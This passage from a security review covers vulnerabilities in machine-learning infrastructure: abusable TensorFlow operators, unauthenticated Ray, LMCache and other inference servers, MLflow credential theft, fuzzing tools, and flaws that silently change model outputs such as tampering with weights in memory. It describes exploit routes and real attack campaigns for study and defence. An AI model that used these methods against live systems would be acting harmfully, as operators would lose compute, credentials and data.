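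The team used 20 of these functions to build four attacks. One leaked files, one exposed the victim's internet address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. ModelScan and the scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub detected none of them. The results show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often criminals use them.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025), a follow-up by two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, helps explain why the scanners failed. The researchers searched TensorFlow 2.18.0 with an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. They found that an operator for printing text can also add text to a file, and that one for debugging can send data to another computer. Scanners look for operators with obviously risky names, such as ReadFile, and the names of these two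 do not stand out. Nabeel and Starov found no operator that starts a program directly, but in one of their demonstrations the model saved a script where the victim's command line would run it later.

TensorFlow's developers cannot fix this by adding a missing check, as they would for an ordinary flaw. Removing the operators would break legitimate models that need them, and TensorFlow's security policy already warns that anyone who supplies a model can execute code. Loading a suspicious model in isolation may not reveal an attack either, because the TensorAbuse attacks take effect when the model makes a prediction. A scanner would have to run the model as well as load it, like the monitoring system in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026).

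Keras's TFSMLayer loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from a location given in the configuration. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462*, Keras 3.13.0 did this even with safe mode on, so a .keras file without any Python code could still run an attacker's TensorFlow graph. The safe mode check for stored Python code did not catch the graph, because a graph contains none. Keras 3.12.1, a security update to the older 3.12 line, refuses to load the layer unless the user turns safe mode off.

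## Flaws in inference servers and cluster software

A model file can do harm only after someone loads it. Inference servers and cluster software, which spreads a program's work over many machines, also accept data through network ports. An attacker who can connect to their ports doesn't have to wait for a victim to download anything.

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so several machines share the work and constantly exchange tensors, commands and Python objects. Many developers of this software, like those of TensorFlow and PyTorch, expected the machines to be on a private network and left out any check of who sent a message.

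Ray, an open-source framework from Anyscale, is designed to run whatever Python code its users send it, on one laptop or on thousands of machines. Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that open-source Ray had until then enforced no authentication on its dashboard or programming interface. According to Ray's *Security* page, anyone who can connect to the dashboard or to the services that accept jobs can run arbitrary code on the cluster.

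An intruder on a machine running this software usually finds more than on an ordinary web server, including the model's weights, users' requests, keys for cloud storage and databases, and GPUs that cost several dollars an hour to rent. Some of the software runs as root, the account with full control of a Linux system.

Ray's developers hold that security should be enforced by the network around a cluster. They ask users to run clusters on an isolated network, run only trusted code, and use separate clusters for work that must be kept apart, since Ray does not isolate jobs from one another. Their position is reasonable with regard to the code itself, because software built to run any program cannot distinguish a harmful one from an experiment. However, for years Ray did not authenticate the users submitting programs, although it could have.

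### Messages that carry code

LMCache is an add-on for vLLM, an open-source inference server, and other servers that run large language models. It stores the intermediate results that a model computes for each piece of text it reads, so that the server can reuse them when the same text comes back.

In its multiprocess mode, LMCache runs as a separate server, and the processes that run the model connect to it through ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the connection had no authentication and that the server unpacked one kind of data with pickle, which lets the sender name functions for the receiver to call. The server unpacked this data while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A single message could therefore run a command,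 and would do so as root in the project's official containers.

JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.8, when no fixed version existed. The score applies only to some installations. LMCache does not open the port when it runs inside a single vLLM process. In multiprocess mode it listens by default on localhost, an address that only the same computer can reach. The installation is exposed if an operator chooses an address that other machines can reach, as people do when they want several machines to share one cache. LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, listened on every network interface.

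JFrog advised operators to restrict the port to the local machine or a trusted cluster network until a fix came out. A firewall reduces the risk, but any machine that can still connect can run code. By 16 October the developers had released version 0.5.6, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The new version replaces pickle with a format that accepts only a fixed list of data types. The developers also changed the examples to use localhost and stopped running the containers as root. These two changes may prevent as much harm as the new format, since operators often copy examples without reading the security notes.

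The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache. In one, the user reported that customers sharing a server could read each other's cached data. LMCache's maintainers had not confirmed any of the six reports when The Hacker News published its article.

A related flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-105756, allowed a request with a malformed cache_salt to crash a server using LMCache's multiprocess mode. The cache_salt is a value that keeps different users' cached results apart. Because it arrives in an ordinary request to the model, a firewall that closed every internal port would not have stopped the attack. The flaw affected versions before 0.30.0, which was released on 22 September. It has a severity score of 6.5 and does not allow code execution.

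### The same code in several projects

LMCache's combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and a missing login had appeared earlier in other software. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces it through six other projects, beginning with Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Llama Stack used recv_pyobj, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that both receives a message and unpacks it with pickle. The function is convenient between trusted programs, but Llama Stack used it on a port that required no login. After Meta fixed the flaw, Oligo's researchers searched other inference software and found nearly identical code.

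| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check of the sender |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

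Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ and blamed it on copied code. The evidence for copying is strong for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo also found that Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is weaker for the other projects. Programmers at Meta and NVIDIA may have chosen the same convenient function independently, since its documentation, as Oligo points out, rarely warns of the danger. In either case, fixing one project did not fix the others. The first vulnerable version of LMCache came out in October 2025, a year after Meta's fix.

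The fixes differ in strength. Meta and Modular removed the cause by replacing pickle with JSON or MessagePack, formats in which a message cannot specify a function to call. NVIDIA kept pickle but required each message to carry a code computed from its contents and a secret key, so attackers can send commands only if they steal the key. vLLM's older engine remained vulnerable, as DigiconAsia noted, so the new default did not protect users who had switched back to it.

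It is unclear how many systems an attacker could have reached. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in use. But ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, and many of those ports may be unrelated to machine learning or pickle. The severity of the Llama Stack flaw is also uncertain. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two scores for it, 6.3 and 9.3.

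### An empty tensor in llama.cpp

A server that mishandles memory can still be vulnerable even if it doesn't use pickle. llama.cpp is a C++ program for running language models on ordinary computers. When a model is too large for one machine, a user can run llama.cpp's remote procedure call (RPC) server, which lets one computer run functions on another, on a second machine to use its memory and processors. The main program then sends tensors and commands to the server over the network.

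One of these commands copies a tensor from one place in the server's memory to another. The client supplies the destination address, so the server has to check that it lies inside a buffer, a block of memory reserved for such data. If the buffer occupies addresses 5,000 to 6,000, for example, the server should refuse to write at 4,000. But if the client declared that the destination tensor had zero elements, the check accepted an address below the start of the buffer, and the server wrote data there. This mistake may be easy to make, because an empty tensor takes up no memory and so seems unable to be out of bounds.

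ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reproduces the official description of the flaw, which appeared on 26 November 2026. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the server or run code without logging in. The attacker did not have to guess memory addresses, because a client could get a buffer's address from the server with an ordinary command.

TensorFlow's SparseFillEmptyRows operator also failed on empty tensors, but an attacker needed an application that passed on tensors of their choice, whereas a client of the RPC server can describe any tensor. The RPC server flaw scores 9.3 and affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658. It exposes only people who run the server on an address that others can reach, and someone who runs a model on a single computer has no reason to start the server. On the day of publication, ThreatRoundup listed no public exploit or known attacks.

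### Shared memory in NVIDIA Triton

Triton is NVIDIA's open-source inference server, which runs models from several frameworks. In August 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz described how an attacker could combine three of its flaws to take control of a server without logging in. All three were in the Python backend, the component that runs models written in Python.

The backend runs in a separate process from the main Triton server and exchanges data with it through shared memory, a region that both can read and write. An oversized request caused an error message that included the region's internal name (CVE-2025-23320). The leak mattered because Triton also lets clients register their own shared memory, to avoid copying large tensors, and it did not check whether the name a client gave belonged to one of its private regions. An attacker who learned the name could therefore read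 and change the messages between the two processes. Two further errors, an out-of-bounds write (CVE-2025-23319) and an out-of-bounds read (CVE-2025-23334), could then lead to code execution.

NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in Triton 25.07. A server was exposed if it included the Python backend and strangers could send it requests. Inference servers commonly accept requests from strangers because they are built to answer requests, so Triton is harder to keep on a private network than LMCache's internal port or llama.cpp's RPC server. Wiz reported no attacks that used the flaws.

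### How a web page reached Ray

Ray's developers expect many people to run it on their own computers. On a laptop, its dashboard normally listens on localhost, so no other machine can connect to it directly. But a web browser on the same laptop can connect to it, and the browser runs code from the sites the user visits.

Browsers normally limit what a page from one site can do to another, and they tell sites apart largely by name. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker owns a domain name and controls the DNS record that translates it into an IP address. The record first points to the attacker's server, which delivers a page. The attacker then changes the record to point to the visitor's own computer. The browser treats the page and the local service as one site, so the page's code can send requests to Ray on that computer.

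Ray's developers had anticipated requests from web pages. Each request a browser sends includes a User-Agent header that identifies the browser and almost always begins with "Mozilla", so Ray rejected jobs sent with such a header. Corgea's *CVE-2025-62593* explains that the developers had assumed a page's code could not change this header. Firefox and Safari allow it to, so a hostile page could change the header and submit a job, which Ray then ran as a command on the laptop.

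GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the flaw in Ray to the developers' "longstanding decision" not to require authentication. Ray 2.52.0 fixed it by also rejecting requests with certain other headers, which browsers add and a page's code cannot alter.

Assessors disagree somewhat about the flaw's severity. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) gives it a score of 9.4, while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* entry rates it "Important" rather than "Critical" because the victim has to visit a malicious page. That condition is easy to meet, since a malicious advertisement on an otherwise harmless site is enough. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), an attacker could also use the same method against Ray on nearby machines, so an employee's browser could give an outsider a way to reach a cluster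 behind the company's firewall.

This case is a problem for the view that the network should provide the protection, because a developer who ran Ray only on localhost had followed the advice as most people would understand it. Ray's developers name running it locally as one of its normal uses, and hardly anyone programs on a computer without a browser. This weakens the possible reply that a laptop with a web browser is not the "safe network environment" they ask for. Network isolation keeps out strangers who connect directly, but it is much less effective when a program already inside the network, such as a browser, carries their requests.

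Requiring a secret token in every request would have stopped the attack, because the hostile page would not have known the token. The Ray release that fixed the flaw also added support for such tokens, but they were off by default. Upgrading alone therefore blocked attacks through the browser but did not protect a dashboard that other machines could reach.

According to Ray's guide to tokens, later releases turn them on by default, version 2.59 for local clusters and version 2.61 for all clusters. In version 2.59, however, if a user starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists yet, Ray prints a warning and runs without one. The developers still describe tokens as an addition to network isolation, partly because Ray sends them unencrypted over HTTP.

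### Attacks on Ray clusters

On 17 August 2026 CISA added the browser flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to update Ray or stop using it. CISA did not describe the attacks, so it is unclear whether they came through web pages, who carried them out or how many people they affected.

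At least one group had tried to exploit the Ray flaw much earlier. In *RondoDox Botnet*, Godinho used decoy servers that record attacks to study a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control. Its operators first tried the flaw on 24 November 2025, two days before its CVE entry appeared. They had evidently been reading about new vulnerabilities but missed a detail of this one. Their request identified itself as "Mozilla/5.0", the one kind of name that Ray blocked, so the attack would have failed.

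Attackers can send a job to a Ray server exposed to the internet, and Ray will run it, so they don't need the browser flaw. Ray's developers dispute that this is a vulnerability, but it is catalogued as CVE-2023-48022, and criminals have used it in at least two campaigns. Oligo reported the earlier one in March 2024, after attackers had broken into thousands of these servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data.

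*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, by a different group, that may have begun in September 2024. The attackers looked for exposed dashboards by sending out small jobs that would contact their server if they ran. On clusters that responded, they used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine. They also used captured clusters to search for new ones, so the campaign could spread with little human effort.

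The attackers again mainly mined cryptocurrency. Their software used only about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors, so that the owners' work could continue and the theft was less obvious. It also used the GPUs in a way that Ray's dashboard did not register, so a busy GPU appeared idle. Several gangs were competing for the same machines, and the attackers' scripts shut down rival mining programs and blocked their connections.

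On some clusters, the attackers could reach data as well as computing power. One cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another, the attackers found the password for the main account of a company's production database. A third gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, most of what its owner had produced over several years. The attackers could also see the requests users sent to applications.

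Removing the attackers' files had little effect. They had kept their software on GitLab, a code-sharing site, until GitLab deleted their account on 5 November 2025. Five days later they were using GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count includes every server an attacker could reach, whether or not it was compromised, and some decoys. Their company, Oligo, also sells protection against such attacks. Even if the true figure is much smaller, many users have not followed the instruction to keep Ray on a private network, or do not know about it.

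### Stolen cloud credentials

MLflow is an open-source platform that teams use to record experiments and track models. It can send a webhook, an automatic message to a web address, when, for example, someone registers a new model. Users can test a webhook by having the MLflow server send a message to the address and return the reply.

This is risky because the server can often reach places that its users cannot. One is the metadata service, an internal address where a rented cloud machine can get temporary credentials for its owner's storage and databases. MLflow therefore checked the address before sending anything. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) describes two gaps in the check. MLflow examined only the original address, so an attacker could supply a harmless one that redirected the server to an internal one. It also looked up the site's numerical address again when it sent the message,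 and by then the answer could have changed, much as in the attack on Ray. The test required no login and returned the reply to the attacker.

Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported that attackers were using the MLflow flaw to steal credentials and secrets. The security company watchTowr told SecurityWeek that attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 19 August 2026, two days after adding the Ray flaw, and gave federal agencies two weeks to act. TheDropTimes' *Actively Exploited MLflow Flaw Can Expose Cloud Credentials* (2026) notes that official sources named neither victims nor attackers.

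All versions before 3.15.0 have the flaw, but an attacker must be able to reach the MLflow server to exploit it. The worst outcome, credential theft, also requires a metadata service that returns credentials in response to such a request. An office server without cloud access has no such credentials to expose, though an attacker could still use it to read pages from other internal systems. The metadata service itself was never open to the internet, but a trusted program inside the network passed on the outsider's request, as with Ray on a laptop.

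In other cases, operators had turned authentication on but left the key at a value that anyone could look up. LiteLLM, the package that gives programs access to many companies' language models, can also run as a gateway, a shared server that holds an organisation's access keys. Wiz tested 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet and found that 294 accepted the example administrator key (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways*, 2026). With that key, an intruder could obtain the organisation's keys for its model providers and, in Wiz's tests, also gain access to cloud accounts. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes real attacks on LiteLLM gateways and other exposed AI systems, in which intruders collected credentials, set up ways to return and mined cryptocurrency.

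## Flaws that change a model's answers

Some software flaws make a model return a wrong answer while the program seems to work normally. This effect is peculiar to machine learning, whereas intruders who mine cryptocurrency or steal passwords use a machine-learning server much as they would any other computer. The wrong answer can come from a stray write to memory, a difference in how two programs decode the same file, or a framework that computes something other than what the developer wrote.

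A wrong answer helps an attacker only if someone relies on it, for example to spot intruders or identify malware. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws that change a model's answers in widely used open-source software. They tested OpenCV, which can detect faces in images, and Malheur, which sorts malware into families by its recorded behaviour. They also examined scikit-learn and libarchive, the library Malheur uses to unpack files.

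| Software | Flaw | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory error when releasing a matrix (CVE-2016-1516) | Code execution |
| OpenCV | Memory error when releasing a matrix (CVE-2016-1517) | Crash |
| OpenCV | Faulty decoding of some valid JPEG files | Undetected face |
| libarchive | Memory error when unpacking an archive (CVE-2016-1541) | Code execution |
| Malheur | Inadequate bounds check | Malware in the wrong family |
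| Malheur | Loss of numerical precision | None found |
| scikit-learn | Loss of numerical precision | Wrong predictions |

Three of the seven flaws changed a model's answers directly. An attacker who can execute code can also change the answers, but that is harder to hide. Stevens and colleagues write that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged all three of its flaws by January 2016, which seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' later statement that the developers had not confirmed them.

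### Writing to the model's memory

Malheur turns each malware report into a row of numbers, keeps the rows in memory and groups similar ones together. Because its bounds check was inadequate, a corrupted archive could make it overwrite other samples' rows. A malware author could therefore submit one file and change how Malheur classified programs other people had submitted.

Stevens and colleagues switched off address randomization for their demonstration. This standard protection places a program's data at unpredictable addresses, and with it on, an attacker would need a second flaw that reveals those addresses. The paper doesn't say how many samples ended up in the wrong family, so the size of the effect is unclear. Malheur's developer fixed the flaw in March 2016.

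Xiao and colleagues suggested two ways to change an image classifier's answer through memory errors like those in OpenCV. An attacker could overwrite the stored result, or redirect the program so that it skips parts of the model or runs them in the wrong order. They demonstrated neither attack, but they did get a remote shell on Caffe's sample classifier, which shows that an attacker could take over such a program and make it return any label.

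Overwriting the result directly is probably hard. The decoder runs before the model, so if the program handles one picture at a time, the model's scores will replace whatever the attacker wrote there. The attacker would instead have to overwrite something the program does not recalculate, such as the list of category names.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are another such target. The photograph service loads them into memory once, at startup, and uses that copy for every picture. The model's last operator usually adds a learned constant to each category's score. If an attacker raised the constant for "toaster" in memory, the service would label many later pictures as toasters. Comparing the model file on disk with the original would not reveal the change, because the file would stay the same. Restarting the server would correct the error but also erase the evidence.

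A careless write to a model's weights would be much easier to notice than a targeted one. Flipping a single bit of a 32-bit floating-point number can change 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would dwarf the other values in the calculation and make the model useless. To cause a subtle error, the attacker has to know where a particular weight is stored and control what the program writes there.

On a GPU, a model's weights are in the same memory as the tensors that operators read and write. Li and colleagues made PyTorch's transposed convolution write outside its tensor on a GPU, sometimes without an error message. Such a write could damage weights, but they did not use it to change a chosen weight. The flaws that Wiz found in NVIDIA's Triton server may have offered an easier way to falsify answers, because they let an intruder alter the data that passed between the main server and the process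 running the model. That data would normally include the model's answers.

### Two decoders, two pictures

The OpenCV flaw that hid a face required no memory corruption. Stevens and colleagues began with a head-and-shoulders photograph in which OpenCV's sample program detected a face, then used a fuzzer to alter the file repeatedly. Because fuzzers detect crashes but not wrong answers, the team changed the sample program to crash whenever it found no face.

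After 10.1 million variations, the fuzzer produced a valid JPEG file that looked like an ordinary portrait in Google Photos but that OpenCV decoded incorrectly. The detector therefore received a damaged picture and found no face. The method worked in all five trials.

Decoders can differ in this way when, for example, one stops at an unexpected value and leaves the rest of the picture blank, while another skips the value and continues. Checking each file with a second decoder may not help. Pillow rejected all but seven of the 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV, but it accepted the ones that hid a face because they were correctly formed.

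Stevens and colleagues argue that this attack does not depend on the learned model. This is plausible, because no detector can find a face in pixels that don't show one. But they report results for only one detector, and a better one might recognise a face in a partly damaged picture.

The same mismatch could help an attacker hide poisoned images from someone checking the training data. Xiao and colleagues argued that even a small discrepancy in how much of a file is read could cause a wrong classification, but they did not build an attack.

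### Calculations that differ from the developer's code

A program can also calculate the wrong result from the right data. The scikit-learn flaw involved linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a learned coefficient and adding the results. Python can store very large whole numbers exactly, but the 64-bit floating-point format rounds some of them. For example, 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992.

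scikit-learn checked that the training and test data had the same type. Stevens and colleagues got around this with NumPy's "object" type, which lets each element keep its own Python type. Two arrays could both count as "object" even if one held whole numbers and the other floating-point numbers. With very large values, the loss of precision drastically changed the learned coefficients and led to wrong predictions. The team put these values into the arrays with its own Python code. Someone who only sends a data file usually cannot choose the Python types, so this attack seems less practical than the one on OpenCV.

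They also warned about NaN ("not a number"), which stands for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero. Most calculations that include a NaN produce another one, so it can spread through a model. If the error measured during training is always NaN, training may continue forever without improving the model. They described this danger but didn't demonstrate an attack.

A more recent example comes from PyTorch, which normally runs in eager mode, carrying out each operator as soon as Python reaches it. A developer can instead use torch.compile, which first translates the model into faster code, often by merging several operators. Both methods should give the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences.

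NVD's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025) concerns PairwiseDistance, a function that measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. With the setting p=2, it squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. According to the entry, the function gives incorrect results "when eager is used".

The original bug report contradicts this. A copy on Hugging Face shows that its author ran the same small program in three ways in April 2025:

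| Method | First distance | Second distance |
|---|---|---|
| Eager mode | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |
| Compiled | 23.1078 | 21.4387 |
| Eager mode with 64-bit numbers | 22.9208 | 22.6405 |

The eager results match the more precise calculation, so the compiled ones are wrong. The second distance is off by about 1.2, more than 50 times the difference the author's check allowed. The report's title ends with "outputs incorrect results with eager", which probably meant "compared with eager". Whoever wrote the CVE entry seems to have misunderstood it.

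Other catalogues copied the mistake. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46148* attributes the flaw to "the eager method", as does the AI-written analysis in OffSeq's *CVE-2025-46148*. A user who trusted these descriptions might switch from eager mode, which calculates correctly, to the faulty compiled code.

The entry lists versions up to 2.6.0, but the bug report describes the error in a later development build. The entry also names only the distance function, although the test program padded, reshaped and split a tensor before measuring the distance. The error may therefore have come from how the compiler combined these steps.

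The severity rating is also unreliable. According to CIRCL's *ghsa-m7x9-2m87-mqhf* (2025), the assessor recorded a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, even though the flaw alters results and discloses nothing. Correcting this would leave the score at 5.3, because the formula weights both kinds of loss equally. The rating also assumes that anyone on the network can exploit the flaw without an account, which is a more serious problem.

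In practice, the developer decides whether to compile a model, so a user who uploads a photograph can only look for one on which the compiled model makes a mistake that helps them. Suppose a face-recognition service treats two photographs as the same person if their distance is below 22. With the numbers above, eager mode would reject the second pair and the compiled version would accept it. Someone who supplies the model has more control, and could in principle design one that passes its tests in eager mode but gives different answers once the developer compiles it.

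Red Hat's *torch.compile outputs incorrect results when applying `add_` on transposed tensor* lists a problem similar to PairwiseDistance's as unresolved. The error occurs when a compiled program swaps a tensor's dimensions, adds to the tensor in place and then reshapes it.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors silent bugs, because the program neither crashes nor reports a problem. It describes an automatic testing tool that found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in PyTorch, 74 per cent of which had been there for more than three years. A common test, which compares results from a CPU and a GPU, could not detect 96 per cent of them. That test might also have missed the PairwiseDistance error, because it affected compiled code on both kinds of processor.

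Zhang and colleagues distinguish nine types of silent bug. Some, such as those that cause slow performance or misleading messages, don't change a model's answers. The types that matter most here are wrong outputs, models that change when saved and reloaded, and wrong gradients, the values that determine how training adjusts the weights. The team was looking for programming errors, not attacks, so the 31 bugs are better evidence of how long wrong results can go unnoticed than of how many bugs an attacker could exploit.

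### Comparison with adversarial examples

To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually needs a copy of the model, a similar model or a way to query the model many times. An attacker exploiting a software flaw needs to know which software the victim runs. If that software is open source, the attacker can make millions of attempts on their own computer, as Stevens and colleagues did, and send the victim only the file that works.

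| Cause of the wrong answer | What the attacker needs | Whose answers can change | How the owner could identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Access to the model or a similar one | The attacker's own input | The error remains after a restart or a library update |
| Write to the weights | A memory flaw and usually the right address | Everyone's | The error disappears after a restart |
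| Different decoding | A file that the model's decoder misreads | The attacker's own input, or everyone's if the model trains on it | Two decoders produce different pixels |
| Compilation error | An input or model that triggers it | Anyone's who sends such an input | The answer changes in eager mode |

The owner can use these checks only after suspecting a problem. All models make mistakes, so one strange label is unlikely to prompt an investigation. In the decoding attack, even looking at the picture may not help, because the owner's image viewer may display it correctly.

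Stevens and colleagues overstate the difference when they call attacks through software flaws "strictly more powerful" than adversarial examples. The Malheur flaw is more powerful in one respect, since it lets an attacker alter the stored data of other people's samples, which an adversarial example cannot do. But the attack on OpenCV affected only the attacker's own picture, as an adversarial example does. A software update can also stop that attack, while an adversarial example works even on a program without flaws.

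### Attacks outside research

The evidence is strongest for the decoding attack, which worked from start to finish on OpenCV's sample face detector, though not on a deployed security system. The Malheur attack worked on a real tool, but with a standard protection switched off. PyTorch's wrong calculation is well documented, but the bug report does not describe an attack.

Neither Stevens and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report that criminals had used such methods. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-46148* (2025) lists exploitation of the PyTorch flaw as "none", but that assessment dates from the day the entry appeared, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

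In the real attacks on Ray and MLflow, the attackers sought computing power and credentials, which are valuable to almost any criminal. Making a model give false answers is worth the effort only to someone with a specific goal, such as getting past a camera or hiding malware. Victims would also be less likely to discover such an attack, because they might blame the model and retrain it.

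## How the flaws are found

Researchers found many of the flaws in decoders and operators by fuzzing, the automatic testing of programs with unusual inputs. The best-known fuzzers use code coverage as a guide. They record which lines of code each input runs, then keep any input that reaches new lines and alter it further.

Coverage-guided fuzzing works well for an image decoder. Suppose a fuzzer changes one byte of a BMP header and the decoder reads a palette for the first time. The fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further, and eventually the palette may be longer than the space reserved for it.

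Coverage is a much weaker guide to a model's arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues observed that almost all images given to a handwritten-digit classifier follow the same path through the code, because they all pass through the same layers. *TensorFuzz* (2018) makes the same point about neural networks in general. A line that divides by a number runs the same way whether the number is 2 or 0.001, so coverage doesn't show that a fuzzer is getting closer to the zero that would crash the program.

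Operators usually reject random arguments at once. Matrix multiplication, for instance, requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. If a fuzzer picks both numbers at random between 1 and 100, they match on average once in 100 attempts. In tests of whole libraries, *SkipFuzz* (2022) found that about 1 per cent of randomly selected inputs were valid. It also warns that a fuzzer can get a high share of valid inputs by repeating a few safe ones. The most useful inputs pass the checks that developers wrote but break a rule they forgot to check.

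### Learning the rules for arguments

Many tools get past the early checks by learning each function's rules in advance. In *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn documentation into lists of permitted types, shapes and values. Their tool, VistaFuzz, also records links between arguments, such as two tensors that must have the same shape. About 40 per cent of the functions they tested had such links. When VistaFuzz ignored these links, the share of valid inputs for those functions fell from above 95 per cent to between 32 and 52 per cent.

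VistaFuzz tested 7,718 functions in 12 Python libraries. The team reported 74 issues, of which developers confirmed 47 as bugs and fixed 38. It found only 12 of a set of 27 known bugs, though none of the tools it was compared with found more. One reason may be that VistaFuzz follows the documentation. Many operator flaws are missing checks for arguments that the documentation forbids, and an attacker has no reason to avoid those arguments.

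Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, showed that coverage can still be useful for testing one function at a time. Ordinary fuzzers produce strings of bytes, so the team had a language model write a small program for each function that turns any bytes into a proper tensor. The remainder after dividing the first byte by 12 selects one of 12 data types, the second byte sets the number of dimensions, the next few set their sizes, and the rest become the values. Changing the first byte from 19 to 20, for example, gives a tensor of another type, which may run different code in the operator. A finished model offers few such choices, because its layers and shapes are fixed.

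One bug-finding method worked for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions, and reached up to three times as much code as earlier tools. It found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight of them when the paper describing it appeared.

Li and colleagues wrote the rules for their tool, GPU-Fuzz, by hand. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 operators from the documentation. One rule is the formula that links a convolution's input height to its output height. GPU-Fuzz passes the rules to a constraint solver, which searches for numbers that satisfy them all. For example, the solver may return an input 128 pixels high, a kernel of size 5, a padding of 1, and a stride and dilation of 1. The output is (128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126 values high, so the arguments are valid.

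Without extra constraints, a solver tends to return similar answers, often the smallest number allowed. GPU-Fuzz therefore picks one parameter at random, forbids its current value and runs the solver again. These prohibitions accumulate, which pushes the solver towards untried combinations. Each test runs under NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks the GPU's memory accesses and reports a stray write even if the program keeps running.

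GPU-Fuzz found seven bugs in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. Developers confirmed 12 of the 13, including one they had already fixed. Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a tool that builds whole models at random, in five four-hour runs on PyTorch. GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 26 memory errors per run and NNSmith recorded none. NNSmith reported more problems overall, but nearly all were differences in numerical results. The averages probably count the same bug many times, since the team lists only seven distinct PyTorch bugs.

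### IvySyn

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *IvySyn*, began with the C++ code instead of the Python functions that call it. C++ requires programmers to declare the type of every argument, so a tool can tell that an operator expects, say, a tensor and two whole numbers without reading any documentation. Their tool, IvySyn, works as follows:

1. It adds a wrapper to each operator in the framework's source code.
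2. It runs the tests that the framework's own developers wrote. These tests call the operators with all the preparation they need, which a direct call would lack.
3. When a test reaches a wrapped operator, the wrapper reads the types of the arguments. For each type it prepares a pool of awkward values, such as empty tensors, tensors with up to 15 dimensions, zeros and very large positive or negative numbers.
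4. The wrapper calls the operator with one combination of these values after another and records the number of each combination in a log.
5. If the program crashes, the last number in the log identifies the combination responsible. A supervising program then restarts the test, and repeats this until the test ends normally.
6. IvySyn looks up which Python function leads to the faulty operator, writes a short Python program that calls it with the same values, and runs that program to see whether the crash recurs.

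The last step shows developers that ordinary Python code can trigger the flaw. It also filters out many crashes, especially in PyTorch, where many of the faulty operators could not be reached from any Python function.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Operators tested | 412 | 747 |
| Operators that crashed | 103 | 81 |
| Crashes repeated from Python | 86 | 49 |

Developers confirmed 61 of the flaws as vulnerabilities and fixed them, and 39 received CVE numbers. Most of the 135 crashes that IvySyn reproduced from Python could only stop the program. In 76 cases, an assertion failed or the program attempted an impossible calculation, such as division by zero. The team examined 55 of the other 59 crashes and traced 28 to null pointers. In the other 27 it examined, an attacker who controlled the arguments might have been able to read or change other memory.

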